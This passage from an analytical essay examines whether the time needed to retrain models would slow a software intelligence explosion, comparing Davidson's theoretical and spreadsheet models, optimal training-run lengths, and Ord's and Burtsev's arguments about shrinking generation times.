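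With N = 5, the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. With N = 1, acceleration takes twice as long. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most, but progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates.

This agrees with the wait calculation. The optimal run lasts 1/g, so it halves when methods improve twice as fast. A lab that followed this rule would shorten its training runs in the way Davidson assumes.

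Davidson and Houlden later put N + 1 into a simulation with many possible values of p and r. The chance that an explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. For ten years of progress, the chances are 19 and 17 percent. Retraining slightly raises both figures, possibly because it also makes any slowdown in progress more gradual, since labs can let their runs get longer again.

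However, N + 1 probably understates the cost. The extra doubling uses up good ideas like any other, but it adds no AI labour. Let x be the number of doublings of A needed to double the pace. AI labour then doubles only x − 1 times, so the growth formula gives:

p × (x − 1) − (p/r) × x = 1

The solution is x = N × (1 + p), which is 6.5 when N is 5 and p is 0.3.

The result also depends on how software is measured. Davidson and Houlden measure it by how much useful AI labour it provides. They assume that this has recently doubled every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six. Giving up one doubling of training efficiency therefore means giving up two doublings of software. Replacing x − 1 with x − 2 gives x = N × (1 + 2p), or 8. Acceleration would then take 60 percent longer than without retraining, rather than 20 percent.

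### The spreadsheet models

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models of an explosion, one with retraining and one without. Both start just after a lab has used a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP to train the first AI that can do all AI research. The lab can then use the same chips for further work.

In the model with retraining, half the computing power goes into finding better algorithms and half into training the AI further. The other model has the same parameters, but all the computing power goes into research and discoveries take effect at once. In the main example, where N is 3, software would double in 35 days if the AI workforce stayed at its initial productivity.

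With retraining, the explosion starts slowly. Half the chips would take 200 days to repeat the original run with the original methods, so the first weeks of extra training add little. The AI's effective compute is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (These figures come from the note's table. Its text gives 100 times after 200 days, which seems to belong to a case with faster acceleration.) Growth then becomes extremely fast, and effective compute passes a billion times its starting value around day 500.

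The next table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in the models. The last column multiplies the result without retraining by (N + 1)/N, following the theoretical argument.

| N | Without retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run | Theoretical argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

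Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or labs can make large gains without retraining.

### Why the two methods disagree

Davidson's explanation is that in the theoretical argument, labs gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so training is already quick by the time AI does all the research. The spreadsheets instead combine a run of about today's length with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. This could happen if AI took over research suddenly, before labs had shortened their runs. The more gradually AI took over, the less retraining would delay an explosion.

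This explains why a shorter first run reduces the delay, but not why a 30-day run still doubles the time when N is 3. The theoretical argument predicts an increase of only a third. Much of the remaining difference comes from p. In the spreadsheets, research output seems to rise in direct proportion to AI labour, so p = 1. With that assumption, the growth formula reproduces the 1.6, 2.5 and 13 in the note's table. The corrected number of doublings, N × (1 + p), is then 2N, so retraining should make acceleration take about twice as long, as it does with a 30-day first run.

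In Davidson and Houlden's later work, p is between 0.15 and 0.6. At these values, research depends less on having the latest AI, so waiting for that AI to finish training slows research less. The spreadsheets therefore probably overstate how much retraining slows progress, even for a lab taken by surprise.

### The optimal run when progress accelerates

The run-length formula so far assumes a constant growth rate, but it needs only a small change when progress accelerates. Let t* be the date on which software would become infinite if the acceleration continued. For a given N, the efficiency of methods at time t is proportional to:

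(t* − t)^(−N)

Halving the time left until t* multiplies efficiency by 2^N, which is N doublings. The growth rate, N/(t* − t), doubles over the same period, which matches the definition of N.

Now take a developer with a fixed cluster and a deadline T before t*. A run that starts at S uses the methods of that date until the deadline, so:

effective compute ∝ (T − S) × (t* − S)^(−N)

The derivative of its logarithm with respect to S is N/(t* − S) − 1/(T − S). Setting this to zero gives the optimal length, L = T − S:

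L = (t* − S)/N

The best run lasts 1/N of the time between its start and t*. This still equals 1/g if g is the growth rate on the start date. Faster progress later in the run makes no difference because the recipe is already fixed.

Suppose a lab trains one model after another during an explosion in which N is 6, which is Davidson's median after retraining. If the first run starts a year before t*, the lengths are:

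| Run | Months left until t* at the start | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Each run lasts five sixths as long as the one before and starts with methods three times as efficient. A lab that wants the best average model over the whole period should use even shorter runs, for the same reason as under steady progress.

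If this lab planned future runs using the current growth rate, it would make them too long. A year before t*, it would calculate an optimal length of two months. But a run that starts six months later should last only one month.

If N is 1 or less, the best plan is to start at once. The deadline T always comes before t*, so 1/(T − S) is greater than N/(t* − S), and delaying the start always loses more than it gains. At such a low N, almost all the improvement comes just before t*, too late to help a run that has to finish earlier. But this case can't arise if every gain requires a new training run, because retraining raises N by at least one. An explosion with N = 1 before retraining then has N = 2, and the best run takes half the time left.

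The N in the formula is the one for training efficiency, which may differ from the N for software as a whole. In the corrected example above, the pace doubles after eight doublings of software, but those eight correspond to only four doublings of training efficiency. The best run would then take a quarter of the time left instead of a sixth.

At the start of an explosion, a lab may know how fast methods are improving without knowing N or t*. Davidson's spreadsheets assume that algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every month. The growth rate is then 0.693 per month, and the optimal run lasts 44 days, or 42 if hardware also improves 1.35x a year.

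If that rate held steady, a 100-day run would reach 63 percent of the best possible effective compute by its finishing date, and a 30-day run would reach 94 percent. The 30-day spreadsheet is therefore a better guide to what a well-prepared lab would do. But a lab could have good reason to start a 100-day run before AI took over research, because with methods improving 3x a year on a fixed cluster, the limit would still be 10.9 months.

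### Retraining from scratch

In the theoretical argument, labs train each new model from scratch, but Davidson's spreadsheet uses continuous training. The AI keeps the effective compute from its first run, and every further day of training adds to it. According to the note, Ege Erdil made a version that trains each new model from scratch, but the note includes no results from it.

With the parameters of Davidson's main example, continuous training gives the AI 3.3 times its original effective compute on day 120. Suppose the lab instead keeps using the original AI while it trains a new model from scratch, with half the chips doing research throughout and the other half available for training. The best time to start training is then day 125, and the new model reaches the same level on day 248.

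The lab can do much better by switching all its chips from research to training. If all the chips do research for the first 62 days, methods become 5.4 times as efficient. Training on all the chips then takes another 62 days, so the model is ready on day 124, only four days later than with continuous training. The length of this training run equals 1/g on the day training starts, as the wait calculation requires.

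However, the lab does no research while the model trains, so its methods are still only 5.4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 9.6 times under continuous training. Its current AI has caught up, but its methods for training the next one are well behind.

Real labs might do something in between. In the spreadsheet's version of continuous training, old progress keeps its full value when methods change, but OpenAI's experience with Rerun suggests that a model trained from scratch can overtake one that has been upgraded many times.

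### Overlapping research and training

The theoretical argument assumes that research stops during training. Suppose research for a new model takes 12 months and training then takes three, for a total of 15. If AI makes research ten times as fast but training still takes three months, the total falls to 4.2 months, so new models arrive only about 3.6 times as often.

Davidson acknowledges that labs can continue research while a model trains. In this example, they could start a new run every three months, as soon as the previous one finished. The gain is limited because labs may be unable to use discoveries made during a run until the next one, and they must rely on the old model for research until the run ends. Research and training also compete for chips, so the spreadsheet divides the computing power between them.

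### Using the same chips for shorter runs

The lab also has to be able to use its cluster efficiently in much shorter runs. Davidson warns that if it can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

A method that gets the same result from half as many tokens makes it easy to shorten a run, because the chips do half as many training steps of the same size. It is harder to shorten a run with a method that halves the work in each step, because the chips may still need just as long to exchange data. As steps get smaller, the chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

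The first run in the spreadsheets already uses 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, about five times the scale at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that data movement makes three-month runs inefficient. A lab could manage this run with better networks or chips, but a software intelligence explosion by definition cannot rely on further hardware improvements to shorten later runs.

The optimal run would also have to become very short. If N is 6 after retraining, the optimal run length halves with each 64-fold improvement in software, so a 4,096-fold improvement would shorten it from 44 days to 11. Davidson and Houlden think that after AI takes over research, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. If N stayed at 6, an improvement of six orders of magnitude would shorten the optimal run from 44 days to between four and five.

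If training runs could not be shorter than a month, training time would start to limit progress after software had improved only ninefold. If the minimum were a week, this would happen after software had improved about 60,000-fold. The extent to which training time limits an explosion therefore depends heavily on how short a useful run can be.

### Gains without retraining

Some improvements don't require a long training run. Eth and Davidson mention better prompts, better software around the model and short fine-tuning runs. AI researchers might also find ways to modify parts of an existing model or develop a kind of AI that doesn't need long training. If training became the main obstacle, labs would have a strong incentive to look for such methods.

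Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining assumes that every gain is of this kind. A real explosion would probably fall between the two spreadsheets, taking 5 to 16 months with N = 3 and a 100-day first run.

Improvements that the lab can apply to a finished model lengthen the optimal run, as they do under steady progress. If software doubles every month but half of the growth rate comes from such improvements, the optimal run is 88 days instead of 44. The 100-day run in the spreadsheets would then be close to optimal.

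Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that such improvements could sustain an explosion on their own. For example, an AI agent might repeatedly redesign the software that controls it, in only seconds each time, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

### How short a generation can get

Ord also challenges the idea of software becoming infinitely capable by a certain date. The analysis centres on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In most economic models, AI improves continuously, but in practice each generation takes time and improves AI by a finite amount. Capability can therefore become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations occur before then.

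The total time can grow without limit even if each generation is shorter than the last. This happens if the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. But if each takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the length of the first. Runs that always take a sixth of the time left also meet Ord's condition, since each lasts five sixths as long as the previous one.

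A generation also includes the research and the testing of the finished model, however. If testing always takes two weeks, shortening the run from 44 days to 11 cuts training and testing together from 58 days to 25, a factor of about 2.3 rather than four. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs among the factors that could hold back long-term growth, and adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one shorter.

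Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each generation still improves AI by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. In the scenario Ord finds plausible, progress accelerates while generations get shorter, continues at a fast but steady rate once they stop shortening, and levels off as AI approaches its limits.

This means that the number of months to infinity in the spreadsheets is useful mainly for comparing scenarios. It is consistent with Davidson's conclusion that progress would accelerate despite retraining, and Davidson also expects real AI to hit some limit before software becomes infinite. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can keep speeding up its own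 progress without more human labour or training compute. Such acceleration could happen even if generation times had a minimum.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion about the length of the development cycle. Burtsev's model compares how much research benefits from better AI with how quickly research gets harder. However long the cycle lasts, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if the ratio of the two, R, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

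The length of the cycle limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. The effect multiplies by at most R per cycle, so if each cycle takes a time τ, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, even with unlimited research effort. With R = 2, the effect could double every six months if cycles last six months, or every month if they last one. More researchers or chips would not help a lab that had reached this limit, unless they shortened the cycle.

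Capability growth could speed up because each generation brings a larger improvement or because generations get shorter. Only shortening generations can continue all the way to the infinite growth in Davidson's models, so anyone watching for an explosion would benefit from tracking generation times as well as capabilities. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report these times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.
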